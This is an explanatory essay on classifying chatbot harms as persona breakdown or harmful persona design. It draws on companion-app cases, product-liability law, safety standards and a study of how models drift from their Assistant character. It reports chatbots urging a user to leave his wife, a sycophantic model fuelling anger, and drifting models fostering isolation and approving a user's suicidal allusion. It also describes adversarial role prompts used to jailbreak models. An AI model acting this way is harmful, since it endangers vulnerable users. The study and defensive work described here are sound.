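# Chatbots that lose their character and companion chatbots harmful by design: whether incident records should separate them

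## Two kinds of chatbot character and who sets them

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Every chatbot has a persona, which includes a name, a set of traits, a manner of speaking and some relation to the user. ChatGPT and Claude have the Assistant persona, the helpful default character that developers train into a general-purpose chatbot. Companion chatbots such as Replika act as a friend, partner or confidant, and people use them mainly for company, romance or emotional support.

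Reports of serious harm, including suicides, have involved two kinds of chatbot failure. In persona breakdown, the chatbot departs from the character, or persona, that whoever set it meant it to keep. In persona-design harm, the chatbot behaves as its persona prescribes, and the harm comes from the persona. People who keep public records of AI incidents have to decide whether to separate the two, and the answer depends partly on how a chatbot acquires a character and who gives it one.

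### From many voices to one Assistant

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text (books, news articles, code, forum threads) and learns to predict how each passage continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that accurate prediction takes more than grammar. Their example is a story in which a man writes a lukewarm reference for an ex-colleague because he wants the same job. To continue that story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what each person wants. A pre-trained model can therefore draw on many characters but has no settled character of its own.

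*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) puts the same idea in terms of probability. The training text comes from many speakers, each with particular moods, beliefs and goals, but nothing in the text labels them. Call the conversation so far c, the next utterance u and the unknown speaker z. A mixture over speakers then has the form

p(u | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) × p(u | c, z)

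The probability that the model produces u in a given context is the sum, over all possible speakers, of how likely the context makes each speaker times how likely that speaker is to produce u. A long narrative backstory at the start narrows the mixture of possible speakers to roughly one person, which helps explain why a page of description can be enough to make a model speak as a pirate or a girlfriend.

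Post-training, the second stage, narrows the model's range of characters to one main character. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it until the Assistant responds as they want. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists several methods, including fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning in which a second model trained on human feedback scores the replies, and training against a written specification. The resulting chatbot has a fairly consistent voice but loses some of the pre-trained model's ability to take on whatever personality the context suggests.

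Marks and colleagues argue that post-training refines a character the model could already simulate. This would explain why training a model to have one trait can also give it others. When other researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues reason that the training made a malicious Assistant more likely in general. The Assistant can also pick up traits from text that doesn't mention it. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), fine-tuning a model on third-person stories about human characters passed some of those characters' traits to the Assistant. Developers therefore shape the Assistant persona both deliberately and by accident.

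The completeness of this account is disputed, and Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure of it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) notes that post-training usually adjusts only the Assistant's lines, so the model's relation to that character may come to differ from its relation to all the others. The paper's experiments partly support this. Post-trained models were better at distinguishing when they were acting as the Assistant from when they were only processing text. Their output also became less random, and this drop was largest for the default Assistant and smaller for characters assigned by a prompt. If commercial products behave the same way, a companion persona added to a general-purpose model may be less stable than the Assistant underneath it.

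*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Values must stay consistent, but behaviour may vary, so someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona. By that standard, a chatbot that becomes gentler when the user is upset has not lost its character, but one that starts to approve of what it earlier warned against may have.

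### The layers at which a persona can be set

Training sets the lowest layer of a chatbot's character. Some developers publish what they are aiming for. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, a long document on the character and values the company wants. Outsiders can compare a chatbot's reply with the developer's stated intention if such a document exists, but otherwise they have to infer the intention.

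The company that runs a product adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes each conversation and that users normally do not see. The prompt may set the chatbot's name, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. The company need not be the model's developer. A bank, for example, can run its own named assistant on a model it rents. The prompt affects more than word choice. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which system prompts, example dialogues and training data all shifted the same patterns inside the model for traits such as sycophancy.

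On some platforms a member of the public writes the next layer, a character card. According to the documentation of SillyTavern, an open-source program for chatting with characters, a card has fields such as a description and a scenario. The program fills in the user's and the character's names and inserts the text of these fields into what it sends to the model. A card can also include its own main prompt, which overrides the program's. Character.AI uses different fields, but its user-created characters are also built from text that a user supplied. On Replika, this layer consists of settings that the user chooses for a private companion.

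Users can also set a chatbot's character through conversation, either deliberately, by asking a general assistant to talk like a late grandfather, or without meaning to. Anthropic describes simulations with three openly available models in which coding conversations kept the model close to its Assistant persona, while therapy-like talk and philosophical questions about the model's own nature moved it steadily away. Persona drift is a breakdown in character that builds up this way over a conversation.

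These layers can conflict. In an invented example, a user writes a character named Marek, a lighthouse keeper in 1890 who loves whoever visits him and has never heard of computers. The platform's system prompt has a rule for all characters that if a user mentions suicide, the chatbot must stop the role-play, state that it is an AI and give a helpline number. A visitor then writes that she sees no reason to go on. If the chatbot answers as Marek and begs her to stay by the fire, it follows the character card but violates the company's rule. To follow the rule, it has to depart from the card by dropping Marek and giving the number. Deliberately dropping a persona is called breaking character, and here the company intended it.

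Someone who has only the transcript cannot tell which reply would be the departure, because they would also need to know the rules and decide whose intention counts. If the platform has no such rule, Marek's answer is not a departure, however badly the night ends. Separating departure from design therefore depends on facts that are often outside the conversation.

### What Character.AI and Replika sell

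Character.AI, which opened in 2022, is a website and app where people chat with characters, most of them made by other users. A creator can give a character a name, voice, description and greeting, then publish it for anyone to talk to (Engadget, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*). The company's guide for creators, *character book*, describes a quick mode that takes less than a minute and an advanced mode with more powerful tools. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) cites a court filing by US states which says the platform has about 12 million monthly active users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it.

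Messaging is free and unlimited. According to the company's announcement, *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026), a $4.99 monthly plan has offered a daily allowance of premium chat styles, fewer advertisements and more "memory pins", which mark things for the chatbot to remember, since September 2026. The fuller c.ai+ plan removes advertisements and the limit on premium chats. A chat style determines how the replies read. PipSqueak 3 is for general role-play, and ShortSqueak is for quick banter. New chats now use PipSqueak 3 by default, so a character can start to behave differently even if its author has not edited the card.

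Character.AI also writes characters itself. In July 2026 it released three short video series whose characters viewers can chat with after each episode (Vivek, 2026, *Microdramas are booming, and Character.AI is turning it into a two-way obsession*). The author and the platform are the same party for those characters, so it is simpler to decide whose intention counts.

Character.AI barred under-18s from chatting with its characters in 2025. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, while losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. On 2 December the company named a new firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, as the winning bidder for the platform. The Delaware bankruptcy court is due to hold a hearing on the sale on 7 and 8 December. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section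 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service would keep running and adult users would keep their characters and chat histories, but the buyer would not receive any accounts belonging to under-18s. If the court approves the sale, the buyer will own the system prompt and the safety rules, and users' cards will stay as they are.

On Replika, which Luka launched in 2017, each user makes one private companion instead of browsing a public catalogue. The user names it, designs its avatar and picks its personality traits and a type of relationship. Friendship has been free, while romance has required a paid subscription. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion that learns and adapts to its user's personality and preferences, so conversations keep shaping the persona after the user has chosen the settings. Luka and the user therefore share responsibility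 for a romantic Replika, since Luka supplies the template and sells the role, and the user selects it.

### One case of each kind

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a first group of testers. Its system prompt, which testers extracted within days, told it not to disclose its internal code name, Sydney, but it used the name anyway. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, it wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. This departed from the search helper Microsoft had meant to launch, although the name came from the company's own prompt. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model and make it respond in a tone the company had not intended, and it capped conversations at five exchanges.

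The other case comes from a companion platform. Zhang and colleagues open their paper with the Florida mother who sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a romantic relationship with a chatbot there. She alleges in her complaint that he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts and that it continued in its romantic role. If this is true, the danger could arise without the chatbot leaving its persona, because the persona was romantic.

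### Recording how a harm came about

An incident tracker is a public database that records and classifies harmful events involving AI. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which has collected reports since 2020, largely from the press. An entry typically covers who deployed the system, who was harmed and what the harm was. Some trackers also record a failure mechanism, a label for how the harm happened.

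The harm label lets readers count injuries and compare their severity, while the mechanism label helps them decide what to repair. Microsoft's cap on conversation length was a reasonable response to a character that broke down in long sessions. The same cap on a romantic companion would leave the romance in place, because it begins with the first message. A remedy would have to change the character card, the rules on breaking character or the minimum age for users. A tracker that entered both cases as "chatbot professes love to user" would hide that difference. Zhang and colleagues took a similar view. They found no existing database of companion harms, so they built one from Replika users' posts. To help identify root causes, they coded the chatbot's role in each harm as well as the harmful behaviour.

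A mechanism label is useful only if different people who read the same record choose the same one. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It corrects the raw agreement between two coders for the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose that two coders sort 50 invented incident records into "breakdown" and "design":

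| | Coder B: breakdown | Coder B: design |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: breakdown** | 15 | 5 |
| **Coder A: design** | 5 | 25 |

The two coders agree on 40 of 50 records, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder chose "breakdown" for 20 records, a rate of 0.4. Two people labelling at random at those rates would both choose "breakdown" 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the time and both choose "design" 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, which is moderate agreement by a common convention.

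Kappa is sensitive to rare categories. If each coder had found only five breakdowns among the 50 records, and never the same five, they would still agree on 40. But chance agreement would rise to 0.82, and kappa would fall to about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. In a tracker where one mechanism is much rarer than the other, coders can therefore agree on a high percentage of records without agreeing on any of the rare cases.

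## Departure from a design and harm from a design: the conceptual case

To agree on a mechanism label, coders need a shared rule for distinguishing persona breakdown from persona-design harm. They can ask whether the harm would have occurred if the chatbot had kept its intended character perfectly. If so, the persona's design is at issue; otherwise, the breakdown is.

### The counterfactual test

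To apply the test, a coder compares the actual conversation with an imagined one in which the user, topic and timing are the same but every reply fits the intended character. The coder then judges whether the user would still have come to harm. Microsoft intended its chatbot to help with search, and a chatbot that kept to that role would not have told Kevin Roose to leave his wife, so the coder would attribute the harm to breakdown. If the Florida mother's account is accurate, a chatbot that played a romantic partner with perfect consistency would have sent her son much the same messages, so the coder would attribute the harm to the persona.

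If the user would have been harmed even had the chatbot kept to its persona, that does not prove the persona caused the harm, because the user might have come to harm with any chatbot or with none. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm by comparison with two imagined worlds, one with no AI companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. A companion harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been in either world. The persona test adds a third world, with the same companion and persona but no departures from that persona.

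A coder can go through the three worlds in order. If the harm disappears when the persona holds, the breakdown made the difference. If it persists there but disappears with a better persona, the design made the difference. If it disappears only when there is no companion, it comes from having such a companion at all. If it persists in all three worlds, its source is elsewhere in the person's life.

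The answer is rarely a clean yes or no, since a language model picks each reply partly by chance and people react differently to the same words. Let p be the probability of harm when the chatbot departs from its persona and q the probability when it keeps it. The share of the risk that the departure added is

(p − q) / p

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a departure leads to harm in 4 of 100 comparable conversations and the intact persona leads to harm in 1 of 100. The departure then accounts for 75% of the risk. If the intact persona leads to harm in 3 of 100, the departure accounts for only 25%, because most of the risk was already present with the intact persona. A coder who needs a single label could attribute the harm to the departure if its share exceeds one half, much as civil courts ask whether a cause is more likely than not.

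The formula gives the probability that the departure made the difference only if departures never protect anyone whom the intact persona would have hurt. If some do, it gives only the minimum probability. An investigator also cannot measure q for a single case, because engineers can rerun the chatbot many times but cannot rerun the user's response to it.

### Four combinations of persona and outcome

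A chatbot can keep or lose its persona in a conversation, and in either case someone may or may not come to harm.

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Persona kept** | A "possessive boyfriend" character tells a user to stop seeing her friends | A friendly companion eases a user's loneliness |
| **Persona lost** | A general assistant turns into a flatterer and encourages a user's anger | A companion drops its role to direct a user in crisis to help |

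Character.AI hosted a character called "possessive boyfriend". Knox and colleagues cite it as an example of jealous behaviour in companions, though they report no injury from it. A chatbot that played the part well would score high on persona fidelity, and any isolation that followed would be persona-design harm.

The example of the flatterer is based on GPT-4o, one of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update after the model began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, which the company had not intended. The behaviour came from the update rather than from long conversations, so a cap on conversation length like Microsoft's would not have fixed it.

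For companion chatbots that work as designed, Knox and colleagues cite a study in which talking to one eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. They also cite a four-week experiment in which people who used chatbots more each day were lonelier. The second result is a correlation, so lonely people may use chatbots more, but it is a reason not to record a conversation as safe just because nothing went wrong at the time.

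When a companion chatbot prevents harm by dropping its role, it does what most people would want, but it would score lower on a measure of persona fidelity. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, supports this behaviour because it holds that machine learning systems should be robust to errors in their own specifications. A character card that leaves out suicide contains such an error, and a chatbot can compensate by departing from the card when the subject comes up. People who run an incident tracker therefore can't treat every departure from a persona as a failure. They have to establish whether there was harm before they consider the persona.

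### Defects in product liability law

American product liability law distinguishes between products that depart from their design and products whose design is dangerous. The American Law Institute, a private body whose "restatements" summarise the law for judges, published the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability in 1998. Section 2, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints for law students, divides defects into manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings.

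A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it. It has a design defect when the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and failing to do so leaves the product not reasonably safe. A bottle that cracked in the factory has a manufacturing defect. If the design specifies glass that is too thin, every bottle has a design defect, even those made exactly as specified.

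Courts judge manufacturing defects and design defects by different standards. They compare a cracked bottle with the maker's own design, but if the bottle was designed to be too thin, they compare that design with one the maker could have used instead. In the persona test, a coder likewise compares a breakdown with the intended character and a harmful persona with a better one. The burden of proof also differs. Someone hurt by a manufacturing defect does not have to show that the maker was careless, while someone who blames the design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. For chatbots, a claim of breakdown therefore needs evidence of what the company intended, and a claim about the persona needs a workable description of a safer one.

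Lawyers still disagree about how to judge a design. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) describes the decline of an older test, which asked whether a product was as safe as consumers would expect. About half of US states have dropped or restricted it in favour of weighing the product's risks against its usefulness. The choice of test matters for companion chatbots because a user who asked for a jealous partner may expect jealousy. But a court, or someone coding incident records, can establish whether a product matched its design without settling how to judge the design.

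A product can also match a sound design and still be involved in an injury. Open Casebook gives the example of Thomas Jenner, who drove into the Hammontrees' bicycle shop in a car that, as far as anyone knew, was working properly. So a yes on the persona test means only that the design is at issue, and the design may turn out to be sound.

The analogy with manufacturing defects is weak because a factory flaw usually affects only some units, whereas millions of people talk to the same model, and any of them can have the kind of conversation that makes it drift. A lawyer could reasonably call drift that recurs across users a design defect, even if nobody intended the character the model drifts into. Plaintiffs have begun to argue over these categories in lawsuits against chatbot companies.

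### Malfunction and intended function in vehicles and medical devices

Carmakers work with two standards that make a similar distinction. The International Organization for Standardization published the first, ISO 26262, in 2011. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), part of the second edition, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, whether the malfunctions are random hardware failures or systematic ones, such as software bugs.

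Driver assistance exposed a gap in this approach, because a car can brake hard on an empty motorway without a single broken part. ISO (2022) filled the gap with ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". Its introduction notes that the earlier series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make a vehicle deviate from that functionality. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that remain when there is no such fault. It names two sources:

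- An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or error in what the developers asked for. In ISO's example, an incomplete rule for following distance makes a car with adaptive cruise control drive too close to the vehicle ahead.
- A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what the system can do. In another example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes.

ISO acknowledges that these could be read as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they call for different measures. The case for separate mechanism labels in a tracker rests on the same reasoning.

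The line between the two vehicle standards, however, does not quite match the line between persona breakdown and persona-design harm, because both chatbot problems would come under ISO 21448. The closest match is the distinction that standard draws between performance and specification. A chatbot that drifts over a long conversation has reached a limit of the technology, with no broken part, so it resembles the car that misreads the road sign. A companion whose card prescribes jealousy has faulty instructions, so it resembles the car that follows too closely.

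Medical device regulators also separate what a reporter saw from what an investigator concluded. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, maintains a shared terminology for adverse event reports. One list of codes describes the problem with the device, such as an incorrect reading. Another covers the investigation's conclusions, with codes for causes traced to design, causes traced to manufacturing and causes that could not be established.

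Trackers of chatbot harm could work in the same two steps. A newspaper story is often enough to record that a chatbot professed love to a teenager. Evidence of whether its character card called for that may come out a year later in a court filing, or never. Until then, the accurate entry is "not established". The drawback is that a tracker that relies on press reports might have to mark much of its mechanism column that way.

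### Wishes, blueprints and behaviour

AI researchers have their own version of the distinction. A post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sorted safety problems into several types (announced in Vika 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). For problems of specification, they distinguished the ideal, design and revealed specifications, which Analytics India Magazine glossed as the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. According to MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*, the ideal specification is what the creators imagine the system could do, the design specification is the objective that training optimises, and the revealed specification is how the system actually performs.

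For a companion chatbot, the wish might be a friend who leaves the user better off. The blueprint consists of the training objective, the system prompt and the character card. Persona breakdown is a gap between blueprint and behaviour, and persona-design harm is usually a gap between wish and blueprint. In *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Alexander (2018) pointed out that such gaps are not unique to machine learning or even to software, and that machine learning only adds new ways to produce them.

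*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, attributes the gap between intent and stated requirements to omission, ambiguity, conflict or change. All four can affect a persona card, which may fail to mention suicide, call a character "protective" without saying what that covers, contradict the platform's safety rules, or stay unchanged while its audience becomes younger. The paper also defines misbehaviour by what the responsible people wanted, so a program can meet every written requirement and still misbehave.

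The two gaps call for different repairs. *A logical framework to model software development by multiple agents* (2022) describes specifications as normative, meaning that when a program and its specification disagree, developers normally change the program. The paper adds that developers sometimes revise the specification instead, because it is wrong or unrealistic. A breakdown calls for changing the chatbot to match its design, while persona-design harm calls for changing the design.

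The DeepMind scheme does not cover cases where the designers' wishes are themselves harmful. Knox and colleagues mention Meta's internal chatbot rules, which explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A chatbot that followed those rules would behave as designed, and the design would match what the people who approved the rules were willing to accept, so there would be no gap to record. Coders therefore need a standard of harm that does not depend on anyone's intentions, which is why the persona test starts from a harm that has already occurred.

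### What *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* argues

Knox and colleagues study companions from the other end. They begin with traits that could hurt people and ask where the traits come from and what they lead to. They analyse four traits in detail:

- *Absence of natural endpoints.* A companion never dies, moves away or loses touch, so the user has to end the relationship and may feel guilty about it.
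- *Vulnerability to product sunsetting.* The company can shut the companion down, or change it so much that users grieve for it.
- *High attachment anxiety.* The companion is needy or jealous and discourages its user from seeing other people.
- *Propensity to engender protectiveness.* The companion appears to suffer or to need care, and people sacrifice their own interests to protect it.

They discuss fourteen more briefly, including sycophancy, unconditional amiability, tolerance of abuse and perfect memory.

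The paper treats each of its four main traits in the same way. It describes the trait with examples, traces it back to some of eight common causes, such as commercial incentives, training data that contains the trait, and optimisation for the time users spend, and then traces it forward to some of eleven harms, among them reduced autonomy, deception and death. Finally, it compares the chatbot with a better-designed companion. In one example of attachment anxiety, a chatbot tuned to keep people talking reacts badly when its user mentions an evening with friends. The user sees the friends less to avoid upsetting it, and those friendships weaken. A better-designed companion would have told the user to enjoy the evening.

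The paper presents its causal chains as hypotheses. It includes traits that its authors judged plausibly harmful, and it draws on science fiction as well as real incidents. Some links have outside support. In an analysis of several companion apps, users who wrote a goodbye commonly received guilt appeals or other manipulative replies, and Replika users have described feeling guilty about deleting their companions. The paper is a good source of questions for a coder, but it doesn't measure how common any trait is or how often it leads to harm. It calls for experiments, including randomised trials, to find out.

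Knox and colleagues' discussion of attachment anxiety bears on whether incident records should separate the two kinds of case. They count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. Their main example of the trait is Roose's conversation with the Bing chatbot, a search assistant that broke down, but under the same trait they include the "possessive boyfriend," a character that works as written. The same difference appears among the causes they list, which include both training data full of jealous lovers and users who choose controlling characters on purpose. Filtering the training data might help with the former, but it would not stop a user from asking for a jealous character.

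Some of the traits do not involve the persona's content. A companion can be kind, honest and consistent while the relationship with it has no natural endpoint. This counts as design on the persona test, since perfect fidelity to the persona would not remove the harm, but the design in question is the product's. Rewriting the character would help only if the new version gave the relationship some way to end.

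### Where the distinction comes under strain

A chatbot's intended character may not be written down anywhere, but a coder can infer it using ISO's definition of intended behaviour, which refers to what the developer considers the system's normal function, allowing for its known limits. Evidence of this can be found in advertising, default settings, moderation rules and internal messages. Documents from before the incident deserve more weight than later statements, since a company facing a lawsuit has an incentive to call a harmful reply unintended.

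Engineers could also start many fresh conversations with the same chatbot and treat its usual behaviour as the baseline. That would work for Bing, whose trouble came in long sessions, but not for GPT-4o, whose usual behaviour after the update had itself departed from the design. Where the evidence shows that nobody considered a situation, the omission is part of the design. ISO counts an incomplete specification as an insufficiency in itself.

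Several parties may have set a chatbot's intended character, and their intentions can conflict. The coder can then test the chatbot's behavior against each party's intention separately. For Marek, the invented lighthouse keeper, testing against his character card points to a problem with the card, while testing against the platform's rule shows that the platform failed to enforce its own safeguard. Both findings are true and each suggests a repair, so the coder should record whose intention they used.

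The same applies when a company changes a companion on purpose. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its main interface in 2025, users mourned the loss of its character, although the company had planned the change. A coder who classified incidents only by the company's intention could not record that loss.

**A chatbot may be unable to depart from a persona built to be open-ended.** If a character's only instruction is to become whatever the user wants, every reply fits it. The test will then classify every harm as a harm from design, which is correct because removing the limits was a design decision. Similarly, the highest level of driving automation has no restriction on the conditions in which the car must work, so the maker cannot answer a crash by saying that it happened outside the conditions the car was built for.

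On a platform made up of such characters, though, the mechanism label would be "design" in every entry and so be of little use to the reader. A tracker would need a more specific label there, for example one that separates a harmful trait in the card from a missing limit on what users can ask for. But most commercial chatbots have some rules on sex, self-harm or age, and a coder can still record a departure from those.

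The strongest objection to this distinction is that a drift the design made foreseeable is arguably a design fault. Once Microsoft knew that long sessions confused its chatbot, any company that offered unlimited conversations on a similar model was taking a known risk. The Restatement's definition of design defect covers a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative, such as a cap on conversation length, would have reduced. ISO 21448 also allows for conditions that build up gradually until they trigger hazardous behaviour. Even the GPT-4o update had a source in design, since OpenAI traced part of the sycophancy to how it had trained the model.

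Much of the disagreement comes from the word "design", which can mean the character a company wanted or the whole system it built. A foreseeable drift is both a fault in the system and a departure from the character. The persona test concerns only the character and identifies what kind of event took place. How much blame the company deserves depends on whether it should have expected the event. Keeping classification separate from blame preserves information about repair, because a chatbot that drifts needs a more stable model or shorter sessions, however predictable the drift was.

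The reply holds only if trackers record whether the harm was foreseeable. Readers may take "breakdown" to mean "accident", and a company could then use the label to excuse a risk it had known about for years. A field showing whether the company had earlier warnings, such as its own tests, user complaints or similar incidents, would make that harder. But coders would have one more judgement to disagree about, and deciding what a company knew can be harder than deciding whether its chatbot stayed in character.

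## Experiments on assistants that drift from their character

To apply the persona test, a coder has to imagine how a conversation would have gone if the chatbot had kept its character. Researchers can partly test this by measuring how far a model is from its usual character at each turn, then replaying the conversation while holding the model near that character. Christina Lu and four colleagues did both in *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026). They needed access to the models' internals, so they chose three models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

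### Finding the Assistant inside a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which successive layers of the network update. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points fall in roughly the same region whenever a model plays a ghost, the middle of that region can serve as a marker for that character.

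Lu's team listed 275 roles, including editor, consultant, jester, ghost and hive. They wrote five system prompts telling the model to play each role, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. They chose questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A second model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded the answers that did not. For each role, they averaged the activations at a layer halfway through the network over all the tokens in the remaining answers, with separate averages for full and partial performances. They called these averages role vectors.

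The researchers also needed the model's activations when it was playing nobody in particular. They asked the same questions with no system prompt, or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself", and averaged again. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the fully role-playing role vectors

This gives an axis that points from role-play in general towards the Assistant. Projecting an activation onto the axis measures how far it lies in that direction. A high value means that the model is close to its default, and a low value means that its activations look more like those of a model playing another character.

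The idea for the Assistant Axis came from an earlier principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the direction of greatest variation ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant almost at the consultants' end. The Assistant Axis points in much the same direction. The directions that separate characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across about 19,000 responses to ordinary chat messages. The rest probably reflects subject matter and wording.

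To test whether the axis influences behaviour or only correlates with it, the researchers added a multiple of it to a model's activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. When a prompt told Qwen to act as a debugger and the user asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering also worked on models that had only been pre-trained. These models more often described their job as therapist or consultant when steered towards the Assistant, which fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training refines a character the model could already simulate.

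### Which conversations move a model

The main experiment on persona drift covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each of these four subjects, the researchers wrote five user characters and generated 20 topics per character, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. A more capable model played the user. The model under test had no system prompt, so it had no instructions to play any character other than its default.

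Coding and writing conversations moved the models slightly but kept them within the Assistant's normal range. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three models well towards the role-playing end, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept a model near its default. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular person's voice moved it away.

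The researchers then tried to predict the model's position from the user's latest message alone. They converted 15,000 messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and fitted a regression. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu's team concluded that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and much less on where the model was before.

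"Drift" may be a slightly misleading word, because the model may be responding afresh to messages that grow more intense, with little momentum of its own. The evidence for this is indirect, because each message also depends on the conversation before it, and the regressions did not compare the effect of the model's previous position with that of the new message. In one transcript that supports this explanation, an adversarial role prompt pushed Qwen far from its Assistant character, and a run of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back. It then refused a harmful request in half of the reruns. If this explanation is right, a cap on conversation length, like Microsoft's for Bing, would work mainly by giving users less time to reach the messages that cause the shift.

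Models also gave more harmful answers when they were further from their default Assistant character. The researchers started 2,750 conversations by assigning a role and asking a harmless question, recorded how far the reply was from the Assistant, and then asked one of 440 harmful questions. The correlation between the distance of the first reply and the harmfulness of the second was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The character also mattered, as a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, although both were about equally far from the Assistant. Replies close to the Assistant were very rarely harmful, so distance is better understood as a loss of protection than as a harm in itself.

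### Assistants that became companions

Besides computing averages, Lu's team examined single transcripts in which a person or another model played the user. In one, a user told Qwen that they were afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen presented itself as a listener who would never judge. It approved as the user withdrew from other people, and when the user said they would never talk to anyone else, it wrote "I will be with you forever". It also missed a possible allusion to suicide.

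In another conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. The model first said its purpose was to provide assistance. It later claimed it had never interacted with anyone like this user, and Anthropic describes it as gradually taking the position of a romantic companion. When the user alluded to ending their life, Llama responded with approval.

Neither model was instructed to be a companion, yet both ended up offering constant availability and a special bond, which companion apps provide on purpose. Qwen's promise is an example of what Knox and colleagues call the absence of natural endpoints. Someone who read only the last page of either transcript could easily mistake it for a Replika conversation, so a tracker that classifies cases by what the chatbot wrote would group assistants that drift with companion chatbots. The difference is in the system prompt and the opening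 turns, where the assistant replied cautiously. A coder who has only excerpts from a newspaper or a legal complaint may see neither.

The researchers selected these transcripts to illustrate a pattern, so they do not indicate how often assistants turn into companions.

### Holding a model near its default

Steering a model towards the Assistant all the time can damage its other abilities. Lu's team therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls too far from the Assistant end. At a given layer, the model's activation h becomes

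h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. An activation at position 7 gives min(2, 0) = 0, so nothing changes. An activation at position 2 gives min(−3, 0) = −3, and subtracting −3 × v raises its position by 3, to the limit. The part of the activation that does not lie along the axis stays the same.

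The researchers set the limit τ at the 25th percentile of the positions of 912,000 earlier responses, some from the default Assistant and some from role-play. The average default response lies at about that point. They applied this limit at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% on adversarial role prompts, which assign the model a character meant to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic's summary of the same work puts the reduction at roughly 50%. The larger figure comes from the best of many settings the researchers tried, so it may slightly overstate the effect. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Without capping, the adversarial prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut still leaves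 about a quarter to a third of the answers harmful.

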